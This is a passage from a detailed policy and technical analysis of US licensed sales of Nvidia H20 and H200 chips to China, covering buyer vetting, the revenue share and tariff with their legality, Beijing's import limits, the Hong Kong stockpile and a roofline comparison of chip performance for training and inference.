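The buyers' ties are less direct. Some Yindun executives are relatives of the founder of Range Intelligent Computing, a cloud company that serves a satellite programme run by a provincial defence bureau. Yindun also operates partly from a Range data centre. Shanghai Jiatang grew out of Datang Telecom, a state-owned chipmaker that supplies the Chinese military.

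None of this shows that the military has used a licensed H200, or that the Commerce Department broke its own rule. Chinese companies often register at addresses where nobody works, and an assembler might rent factory space elsewhere. But the reporters found the warning signs by visiting buildings and reading corporate records, which officials could also have done before they approved New Matrix. It isn't clear whether they did.

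The rule also has a gap, illustrated by New Matrix and Maginfra, which both appear to have received approval as assemblers rather than final buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a description of physical security only for the company that finally receives the chips, even though an assembler may handle thousands of them first. The ban on Entity List companies covers every party to the transaction, but a newly formed company related to a listed one may not be on the list.

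In September 2025, BIS had tried to cover some of these related companies by extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. That November, it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The ownership rule might not have covered Maginfra anyway, if its connection to Inspur consists mainly of shared staff and patents.

BIS told the Times that it vets all applications carefully, and Nvidia said the sales support American jobs, according to The Insider's *NYT*. BIS's claim is hard to judge because US law keeps most licence applications confidential, and officials may have attached undisclosed conditions to New Matrix's licence. Many large Chinese technology companies have some connection to the military, so a ban on any such tie would exclude many of the most likely customers. The Defense Department, for example, put Tencent on its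 list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, a label Tencent disputes, and the Commerce Department later approved it as an H200 buyer.

### Whether officials can check what happens in China

Liza Tobin, who was China director on the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told the Times she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing the necessary checks. NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026) reported that in January Nvidia had described its customers as vetted by the Commerce Department. But the department relies on Nvidia's certifications, and Nvidia relies on descriptions from its buyers, so a buyer's false statement could pass through the whole process unless someone checked it independently.

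BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It can do this for conditions that apply before export, since officials can inspect Nvidia's sales records and a laboratory can test the chips. After export, officials need help from China's commerce ministry to visit a Chinese data centre. A visit might show that the H200s are still in their racks, but not who had been using them remotely.

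The rule also sets no schedule for reports or inspections after delivery. Individual licences can include such terms, and the State Department may have been seeking some when it held out for tougher restrictions. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) described the rule as a move from strict exclusion to managed access and noted that it raised immediate questions about enforceability.

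The government does have some power over buyers after a sale. It can refuse further licences or put a company on the Entity List, and a company that wants a steady supply of Nvidia chips has reason to avoid both. That threat should deter Alibaba or Tencent, which have large businesses to protect, more than it deters a new shell company, whose owners could presumably set up another.

Licensed sales are still easier to monitor than smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips continue to reach China through universities and through companies in Southeast Asia. Officials at least know how many chips are in a licensed shipment and the name of the first recipient. That information is much less useful if they do not know who is behind the recipient, as may have happened with New Matrix.

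## From a 15 percent revenue share to a 25 percent tariff

In August 2025 the US government asked Nvidia and AMD for 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. It did not put the demand in a regulation, and there were two serious legal objections to it. For the H200, President Trump instead imposed a 25 percent import tariff in January 2026. Nvidia must pay it on H200s bound for China because they have to enter the United States for testing.

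### The 15 percent arrangement

Trump announced the 15 percent revenue share at a White House news conference on 11 August 2025, about a month after his administration promised to let H20 sales resume. He said it followed a request from Jensen Huang to ease the export restrictions, and that Huang had talked him down from 20 percent (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*, NPR). The plan also covered AMD, according to Fortune (2025).

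The next day White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the arrangement. Two weeks later Nvidia told investors in a filing that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia also warned in the filing, quoted by Capital Brief (2025), that a request for part of its revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

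Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told Bloomberg, "If nothing shows up, I've got licenses," according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. She did not think Nvidia had to pay until she saw "a true regulatory document". Officials still had some leverage because they could refuse Nvidia's next application, but they had already issued licences without securing the money.

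It isn't clear whether Nvidia ever paid the 15 percent share. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in its annual report of early 2026, puts revenue under the H20 licences at about $60 million and mentions no payment to the government alongside that figure. The share would have been about $9 million. AMD sounded more willing to pay. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was prepared to pay 15 percent on shipments of its MI308 chip to China.

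### The legal objections to a revenue share

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its authority over exports, bars officials from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. If Nvidia had to promise 15 percent of its revenue to get a licence, the payment looks very much like such a fee.

The government could answer that the law covers the application, while a revenue share comes due only after a sale, or that Nvidia agreed to pay voluntarily. Kress's account partly supports the second argument, because Nvidia received licences without paying. But if the payment was voluntary, the government had no legal means of collecting it. Writing the 15 percent into a regulation would have provided those means, but it would also have made the conflict with the 2018 law much harder to deny.

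Congress could remove the first objection by amending the law, but not the second, which rests on Article I of the Constitution: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it unanimously struck down a harbour charge of 0.125 percent of the value of exported cargo. The government called the charge a fee for using ports, but the Court held that it was a tax because a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbour. A charge of 15 percent of revenue is even less related to the cost of reviewing a licence.

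However, a court might reject the constitutional objection for H20s by deciding that nobody had exported them "from any State". TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and in 2025 Nvidia could ship H20s to China without bringing them to the United States. The objection would be stronger for H200s, which must now pass through an American port.

### How the tariff replaced the revenue share

When Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, he said the government would receive 25 percent. Two weeks later the Commerce Department gave him a report from its investigation of chip imports. It had opened the investigation in April under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed the proclamation that imposed the tariff, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing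 Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The tariff and the new licensing rule took effect the next day.

The tariff applies to chips within two narrow ranges of specifications, and to boards or computers that contain them. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by an international law firm, the ranges are:

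- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second; or
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

The H200 falls in the first range and AMD's MI325X in the second. Other chips that Nvidia might want to sell to China fall outside both.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within a tariff range? |
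|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |

The H100 qualifies for the same easier licence review as the H200, but the tariff does not cover it. The tariff does not cover the H20 either, so the government's only claim on H20 revenue is still the unwritten 15 percent share.

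Trump exempted most chips that stay in the United States. Importers can claim an exemption for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. The data-centre exemption applies only to facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. A smaller data centre might have to rely on another exemption or pay the tariff.

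The tariff is not specific to China. It also applies to an H200 that Nvidia brings to the United States and then sells to a Japanese customer, but Nvidia can avoid it by shipping the chip directly from Taiwan to Japan. The January licensing rule makes such direct shipments nearly impossible for Chinese customers.

American customs law normally lets an importer recover most of the duty on goods that it later exports, through a refund called drawback. Trump ruled out drawback for this tariff. Otherwise, Nvidia could have reclaimed nearly all of the duty once the chips left for China. The government keeps the duty even if Chinese customs officers refuse to admit the chips.

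Another way to avoid the tariff may be to use a foreign trade zone, a supervised area inside the country where companies can bring in goods and export them again without paying duty. Under the proclamation, the tariff applies to chips in such a zone only on "entry for consumption", the customs term for releasing goods into the American market. If a laboratory tested H200s inside a zone and Nvidia exported them from there, Nvidia might therefore owe nothing. Nvidia does not appear to expect this, since it told investors that any H200 shipped under the licensing programme would be subject to the tariff. The licences may also rule out this route.

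### Whether the tariff is lawful

The tariff avoids the 2018 law's ban on fees because customs officers collect it at the border, separately from the licence application. It avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes because, at least formally, it is a tax on imports. The Constitution lets Congress tax imports, and Congress gave the president some of that power in Section 232. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Section 232 allowed the president to charge licence fees on imported oil, not just set quotas.

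A challenger would argue that the tariff is an export tax collected a few weeks early, because importers generally pay it only if the chips are going abroad, and Trump had already promised the government 25 percent of the sales. White & Case conclude that the tariff appears to implement that promise. The Supreme Court has allowed taxes on goods that a company later exports when they apply equally to goods sold at home. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), for example, it upheld a tax on a manufacturer's cheese even though the company had made it for export. The H200 tariff is harder to defend on that basis, because an identical chip bound for a large American data centre is exempt.

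Taxing chips on their way to China also does little to address the security concern Trump used to justify the tariff, which was American dependence on foreign chips. He noted that the country fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. The tariff does create some incentive to move production, since an H200 made entirely in the United States would owe nothing, but the government would then lose its 25 percent.

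Even so, the tariff is probably easier to defend in court than the revenue share. Courts have usually deferred to presidents on what Section 232 allows, and a judge who wanted to uphold the tariff could treat the import and the export as separate events. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, which is trade journalism rather than legal advice, also said that an import tariff was unlikely to face the same scrutiny. The analyses by White & Case and Mayer Brown explain how the tariff carries out Trump's promise but do not argue that it is unlawful.

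A court may never rule on the tariff. The importer is best placed to sue, but Nvidia publicly welcomed the tariff, calling the framework a "thoughtful balance that is great for America", according to Jacobs, in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*. A lawsuit might recover the duty, but it could also put at risk the licences Nvidia needs for the sales.

### What a shipment owes

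If Nvidia sells a batch of H200s to a licensed Chinese company for $100 million and declares that price when the chips enter the United States, the duty is $25 million. The importer pays the duty, and Nvidia counts tariffs in its cost of revenue, so if the price stayed the same, Nvidia would have $75 million left for its other costs and profit.

Nvidia could pass the tariff on to its customers, but because the duty rises with the declared price, it would have to charge about $133 million to keep $100 million. The company says its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in its costs, which suggests it might absorb some of the tariff. But it set its H200 prices for China knowing that the government wanted 25 percent, and it has not published how it and its customers split the tariff.

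The duty could also be much less than a quarter of the sale price. Customs officers normally value goods at the price paid for them when sold for export to the United States. For an H200, that might be what Nvidia pays its manufacturer in Asia rather than what the Chinese customer pays Nvidia. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia's costs were about 25 percent of its revenue. If the same proportion applied to this shipment, the declared value would be about $25 million and the duty about $6 million.

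The same uncertainty affects any estimate of what the government has collected. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October 2026. If the tariff had applied to the full value of those sales, it would have raised $600 million. If Nvidia had declared only its costs, again taken as 25 percent of revenue, it would have raised about $150 million. Some of the sales may not have been subject to the tariff, because the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* pointed out.

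Even $600 million would be about half a percent of Nvidia's revenue for that quarter. The tariff was still in place in November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. But it raises no money from these sales while Nvidia is not shipping the chips.

### Should the government charge for permission?

Critics objected to the government taking payment for chip exports as soon as Trump announced the 15 percent share. Raja Krishnamoorthi said that by putting a price on security concerns, the United States was signaling to China and American allies that its principles were negotiable. Liza Tobin, a former National Security Council official, asked whether the government would next let Lockheed Martin sell F-35 fighter jets to China for a 15 percent commission.

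Critics argue that if H200s would help China's military, they would help it just as much after Nvidia had paid the Treasury. They also argue that charging a percentage gives the government a reason to approve more sales. Trump and Huang's haggling over the rate made the critics' case easier to make, since nobody claimed that a 20 percent share would have made the H20 safer than a 15 percent share.

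Defenders assume that officials have already judged the sale safe. A licence to sell in a market closed to most advanced American chips is valuable, and the government creates that value by deciding who may sell. It seems reasonable for the public to receive some of it. Trump said the H200 policy would benefit American taxpayers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the earlier 15 percent deal as a possible model for other companies selling sensitive technology to China, Fortune reported.

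The defenders' argument is strongest if officials decide on security first and consider the money afterwards. Trump announced the H200 approval and the 25 percent charge together, more than a month before BIS published the licence conditions. That doesn't prove the money influenced the decision. The likely sums are tiny compared with the more than $5 trillion the government collects each year, so revenue alone is a weak motive for approving a dangerous sale. The precedent matters more, because other companies now have reason to think they can bargain over export controls.

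Some critics would oppose the sales however high the tariff. At a House hearing on the day Trump signed the proclamation, Matt Pottinger called on Congress to reverse the policy of exporting the chips, and the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, warned that private Chinese companies buy chips for uses that ultimately help the military.

The H200 tariff is not tied to any checks on Chinese buyers, and it would be easier to defend if it paid for them. According to Mayer Brown, Congress planned to give BIS at least $10 million in the 2026 financial year to enforce restrictions on who uses advanced chips and how. By comparison, the 25 percent duty on the full value of a single $100 million shipment would be $25 million.

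The tariff also works against one of the administration's reasons for allowing the sales. David Sacks and Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to keep using American chips instead of Huawei's. If Nvidia passes the tariff on to those developers, the H200 becomes more expensive relative to Huawei's chips.

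## What Beijing let in, and how many chips arrived

An American licence lets Nvidia ship H200s to China, but the Chinese government decides whether they get in. China does not appear to have published any rule on the H20 or the H200. Its officials have privately instructed companies and customs agents, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who described those instructions to reporters.

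### The H20 summons and the advice not to buy

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned the company. The agency asked Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, hidden functions that could let an outsider locate a chip or shut it down. It noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

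The point about lawmakers was true. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification in advanced chips sold abroad. But Congress had not passed the bill, and the agency published no technical evidence that the H20 already had such a feature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese buyers could still reasonably worry about what a later law might require, particularly since the US government had cut off H20 sales in April with almost no warning.

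Bloomberg reported that officials sent companies notices in August discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. According to the Financial Times, the agencies involved were the internet regulator, the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the electronics industry. The newspaper also reported that some Chinese leaders were insulted by Howard Lutnick's remark about addicting Chinese developers to American technology.

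The insult may have affected the timing, but it does not explain what followed. In September the internet regulator reportedly told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China, and in October customs officers tightened checks on Nvidia chips at major ports. A general wish to depend less on American suppliers fits these steps better than anger about one interview or a suspected flaw in one chip.

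### The customs block on the H200

Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H200, even though it is a far better chip than the H20 and Chinese companies wanted it. In the same week that BIS published its licensing rule in January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told agents not to let H200s in. Officials also called in technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. The Information, a technology publication, reported that officials would make exceptions in special circumstances, such as university research.

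Beijing's position softened within weeks, at least formally. Reuters reported in late January that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s, mostly for large internet companies, during Jensen Huang's visit to China. Officials had not settled the conditions, and no chips arrived for months. In May, none of the Chinese companies with American clearance had received an H200, according to the timeline in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

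Slow American licensing and Nvidia's need to restart production caused some of that delay. By summer, however, Nvidia had both licences and chips, and the main remaining obstacle was Beijing's permission.

### Permission for training, but not for inference

In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, according to a Reuters article recounting the report (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026).

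This policy lets a few leading developers use foreign chips where Chinese ones are weakest, while keeping most of the demand for inference chips for domestic manufacturers such as Huawei. It would be hard to enforce strictly, because the same H200 can be used for training one day and inference the next, and officials would have to rely largely on what the company told them.

The first reported H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Beijing was issuing import licences case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but the article said most of them had to stay outside the mainland in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them.

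Hong Kong is part of China but runs its own customs, so chips can enter the city without permission from the mainland authorities. The United States treats it like the mainland for export licences. An H200 with an American licence can therefore be shipped to a Hong Kong warehouse but still needs Chinese approval to enter the mainland.

Running the chips in Hong Kong would be a poor substitute, because enough electricity and floor space would be hard to find quickly in a crowded city. Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts. A company with 90,000 chips there would need around 115 megawatts before cooling, and 600,000 chips about 765 megawatts.

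### Deliveries from July to November 2026

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed that exports had begun, telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. He also said that "very few" shipments had taken place, and the South China Morning Post reported that this covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. If Kessler's account was roughly right, there was no large stockpile of licensed chips in Hong Kong by mid-July.

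Reuters published much larger numbers on 6 November. Two people told the agency that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. One person said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. Reuters did not name the companies, though ByteDance and Tencent are the obvious candidates after the August deliveries.

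If "several" means three to five companies, 30,000 to 50,000 H200s had reached the mainland with Beijing's approval. That is at most a quarter of the 200,000 that officials had reportedly been willing to consider. Three people also told Reuters that small quantities had come in through intermediaries and indirect routes, but gave no numbers.

Nvidia gave its own figure on 17 November, when Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive the week before, told investors it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October. She added that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China", according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no such sales.

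### How many chips $2.4 billion would buy

If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in that quarter, it would have received only $4,000 for each. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per H200. At that price, 600,000 chips would have brought in about $16.2 billion, equal to 15 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

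Licensed sales to China in the previous quarter were even smaller, at less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, or under $890 million.

The table converts these amounts into chips at $27,000 each.

| Period or stock | Value | H200s at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales, quarter to 26 July 2026 | Under $0.89 billion | Under 33,000 |
| Licensed sales, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | About 89,000 |
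| Both quarters together | Under $3.3 billion | Under 122,000 |
| Reported Hong Kong stockpile | $16.2 billion | 600,000 |

Even if large customers had negotiated a price of $20,000 per chip, the two quarters' revenue would account for fewer than 165,000 chips. The number would be lower if some of that revenue came from networking parts or H20s.

Nvidia's revenue fits well with the reported deliveries to the mainland. If Nvidia sold about 90,000 to 120,000 chips and the internet companies received 30,000 to 50,000 of them, roughly 40,000 to 90,000 remain. Those could be in Hong Kong, in transit or with smaller buyers, but they are too few to account for a stockpile of 600,000.

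### Possible explanations for the Hong Kong stockpile

Earlier sales can't explain the gap. Buyers had received no H200s by May, and Kessler described very few exports by mid-July. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to July could also include sales of only about 33,000 chips. Nvidia had sold over a million H20s to China before April 2025, but the Reuters report was specifically about H200s.

Another possibility is that most of the chips are in Hong Kong but Nvidia has not counted them as sold. A company normally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, which may be after they leave the factory. If Nvidia's contracts transfer ownership only once the chips clear mainland customs, it could have more than half a million H200s in Hong Kong still recorded as inventory.

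A statement by Nvidia makes it plausible that the company owns a stockpile of H200s meant for China. In January 2026 it denied a Reuters report that it was demanding full payment in advance for H200s, and said it would never require customers to pay for products they did not receive. Nvidia could also bear the cost. If it spends about a quarter of the price on making each chip, half a million chips priced at $27,000 each might have cost it $3.4 billion, and it could sell them in other countries if China never admitted them. But nobody has produced a contract or an inventory figure showing that Nvidia owns such a stockpile.

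Indirect evidence also suggests that 600,000 is too high. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data for December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) put the approvals at more than 879,000 chips, out of 3.4 million requested. The approvals include AMD's chips, and Nvidia's share was almost 580,000, according to a Washington Post report that The Insider's *WP* summarises.

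A Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips would therefore be slightly larger than all the Nvidia shipments the United States had approved by May combined. Officials licensed more chips afterwards, so the figure is possible, but it would mean that Nvidia had shipped most of what it was allowed to ship. *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the partisan conservative news site RedState, reports that Nvidia told investors it had made only a fraction of its authorised H200 shipments. If that is right, the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

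The two numbers may be close because Reuters' sources were describing licensed chips that Beijing wanted kept in Hong Kong, whether or not they had arrived. This is a guess, but it fits August reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. It would also explain how such a large stock built up within four months of Kessler's testimony.

Licensed H200s have to pass through the United States for testing, so a shipment of 600,000 should appear in US trade statistics as billions of dollars in exports to Hong Kong. Until someone finds those exports, Nvidia's revenue is the better guide to how many chips it has sold, because the company has to report revenue accurately to investors, while the stockpile estimate depends on two anonymous people.

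### Prices on the unofficial market

The rising price of H200s in mainland China suggests buyers do not expect a large supply soon. At the end of October a seller was offering an eight-chip server for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The price had roughly tripled in a year.

That comes to more than $110,000 per chip, about four times Nvidia's reported price, although a server also includes ordinary processors, memory and networking. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the server price was a quote rather than a confirmed sale. It also cites a university procurement result from 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $66,000. That result is firmer evidence than a trader's asking price, and the listed price is still more than twice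 what Nvidia reportedly planned to charge.

Part of the increase may come from higher memory prices rather than either government's policy. StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of Nvidia's August earnings call, reports that memory prices rose much faster in 2026 than Nvidia had expected. That would make any server more expensive, though probably not three times as expensive. Scarcity is more likely the main cause, because the largest Chinese companies want more Nvidia hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards.

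Chips that the US bans outright are even more expensive. Washington Post reporters visited Huaqiangbei, an electronics market in Shenzhen, where traders openly offered servers with eight Blackwell B300 chips for $3 million to $3.4 million. One trader said the price had been $2 million two months earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, estimated that a similar server would cost $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States.

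The traders blamed the latest increase on tighter American controls, so B300 prices are a poor measure of Beijing's restrictions. But the B300 trade does show the limits of those restrictions. The Insider notes that Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips inside the country. Merchants in Shenzhen were thus selling better chips without American licenses while Beijing held back the H200s that the United States had licensed.

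Some of those better chips have ended up in large data centres. In late November Bloomberg found loan filings showing that a company had installed a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips at a site in Shanghai and put it up as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. How the rack reached China is unclear, but the lender evidently had no problem accepting it. Beijing's import restrictions probably affect well-known companies that order directly from Nvidia the most, since they have the most to lose by ignoring an official instruction.

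### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The halt applies even to chips the US government has already licensed. The obvious commercial reason is that Beijing was letting so few in. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If there really were 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, sending more would have made little sense.

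But Beijing had been restricting the H200 since January, and Nvidia's licensed sales had just had their best quarter. The political situation in the United States changed in November.

On 16 November the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to give Chinese companies remote access. The next day, when Kress announced the halt, Nvidia said its board was forming a committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

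Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, told Agence France-Presse that the timing of Nvidia's announcement "says quite a lot" (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). She thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators that it put compliance first. This seems to explain the date better than anything Beijing did that month, though weak Chinese approvals would have made the sales much easier to give up.

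The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than a week after Kress's statement. He could resume shipments under the existing licences, but the chips would still need Chinese approval. Beijing could get more H200s into the mainland without waiting for Nvidia, starting with however many are in Hong Kong.

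## The H20 and H200 as training and inference hardware

Chinese officials have reportedly let companies apply for H200s to train models but told them to favour domestic chips for inference. The H200 also improves on the H20 most in training, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed. It does 16-bit arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20, so it can finish a training run in less than a sixth of the time. Generating an answer for a single user depends mainly on how fast the chip reads from memory, so the H200, which reads only 1.2 times as fast, finishes the answer only slightly sooner.

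### Specifications

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Speed of links within a server (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,800 | 15,800 |

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200, twice the figure in the table, and its advertised figure for the H100 is doubled in the same way. According to a footnote in the H200 data sheet (Nvidia, 2023), this is the speed "with sparsity", which the chip reaches only when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The table gives the dense speed, which is also the basis for TPP.

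The H20's figures are harder to confirm. A prospective buyer on Nvidia's forum could find the chip's specifications only on unofficial websites and was told to ask the sales team (user 12150073, *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*). The H20 speeds above come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs H20s on a very large scale. The figures are credible because tests on another Chinese cluster reached 89 percent of the H20's stated 8-bit speed and 81 percent of its stated memory bandwidth (Liu, 2026, *Think Before You Grid-Search*). Real programs normally fall short of stated figures by about this much.

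*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the H200's better memory as an upgrade aimed at generating text rather than at peak speed. The H20 also comes in a 141 GB version, which appears to have about 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the same as the H200. That version should be as fast as an H200 on work that depends only on memory.

### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a program on a given chip. The answer depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. The highest speed it can reach is the smaller of two numbers:

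speed = the chip's peak speed, or memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line slopes upwards and then flattens. The crossover, where it flattens, is at an intensity equal to peak speed divided by memory bandwidth. Below that intensity, faster arithmetic makes no difference because the processor already spends time waiting for data, while above it faster memory makes no difference.

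| Crossover (operations per byte) | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 37 | 295 | 206 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 74 | 591 | 412 |

Small differences between versions of a chip can change the crossover substantially. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts it at about 214 for the H100 NVL, which has slower arithmetic and faster memory than the standard H100.

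When a program does 50 operations per byte in 8-bit arithmetic, memory bandwidth limits its speed on the H20, H100 and H200. The H20's reduced arithmetic therefore has almost no effect, and the program runs faster on an H20 than on an H100. At 600 operations per byte, arithmetic limits the speed on all three chips, and the H20 takes 6.7 times as long as either of the others. Between these two levels, the H20 falls behind gradually as the number of operations per byte rises.

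### Generating text for one user

Generating one token at a time takes about two operations for each parameter the chip reads. At 8 bits, each parameter is one byte, so the chip performs about two operations per byte, far below the crossover where computing speed becomes the limit on any of these chips. A 70-billion-parameter model can therefore generate each token no faster than the chip can read its 70 gigabytes of parameters.

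| One token from a 70-billion-parameter model | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read the parameters (milliseconds) | 17.5 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Time for the arithmetic (milliseconds) | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Most tokens per second | 57 | 48 | 69 |

The speeds in the table are upper limits, and real systems fall well short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user and found that the H100 reached only 19 to 31 percent of the speed its memory allowed. Slower chips came closer to their limits, and the L4, which has much slower memory, reached up to 81 percent. Fixed delays, such as the time needed to launch each small piece of work on the processor, take up a bigger share of the total time when the memory is fast.

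Chips also fall well short of their peak memory bandwidth with larger models and moderate numbers of users. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip designed for generating text, tested a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s with 32 users and measured 32 percent of peak bandwidth. The H100s drew 90 percent of their rated power while reading prompts but only 34 percent while generating answers, so much of their arithmetic hardware was idle. The H20 has 19 percent more bandwidth than the H100, but it therefore probably generates text less than 19 percent faster. Its weak arithmetic still slows this work only slightly.

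Memory size also matters because a chip has to store both the model's parameters and a key-value cache, a record of each conversation that the model uses to generate every new token. With 70 gigabytes of parameters loaded, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left for conversations, an H20 has 26 and an H200 has 71. Nvidia claims that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast as the H100, which is more than the 1.43 times that bandwidth alone would explain. According to Nvidia's small print, the H200 served 32 requests at a time in that comparison and the H100 only 8. The comparison is a fair way to show the benefit of extra memory, but it does not mean that each user gets an answer 1.9 times as fast.

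For the biggest models, the minimum number of chips a company needs depends on how much memory each chip has. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. That is too much for a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes, but it fits on one with eight H20s (768 gigabytes) or eight H200s (1,128 gigabytes).

### A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3

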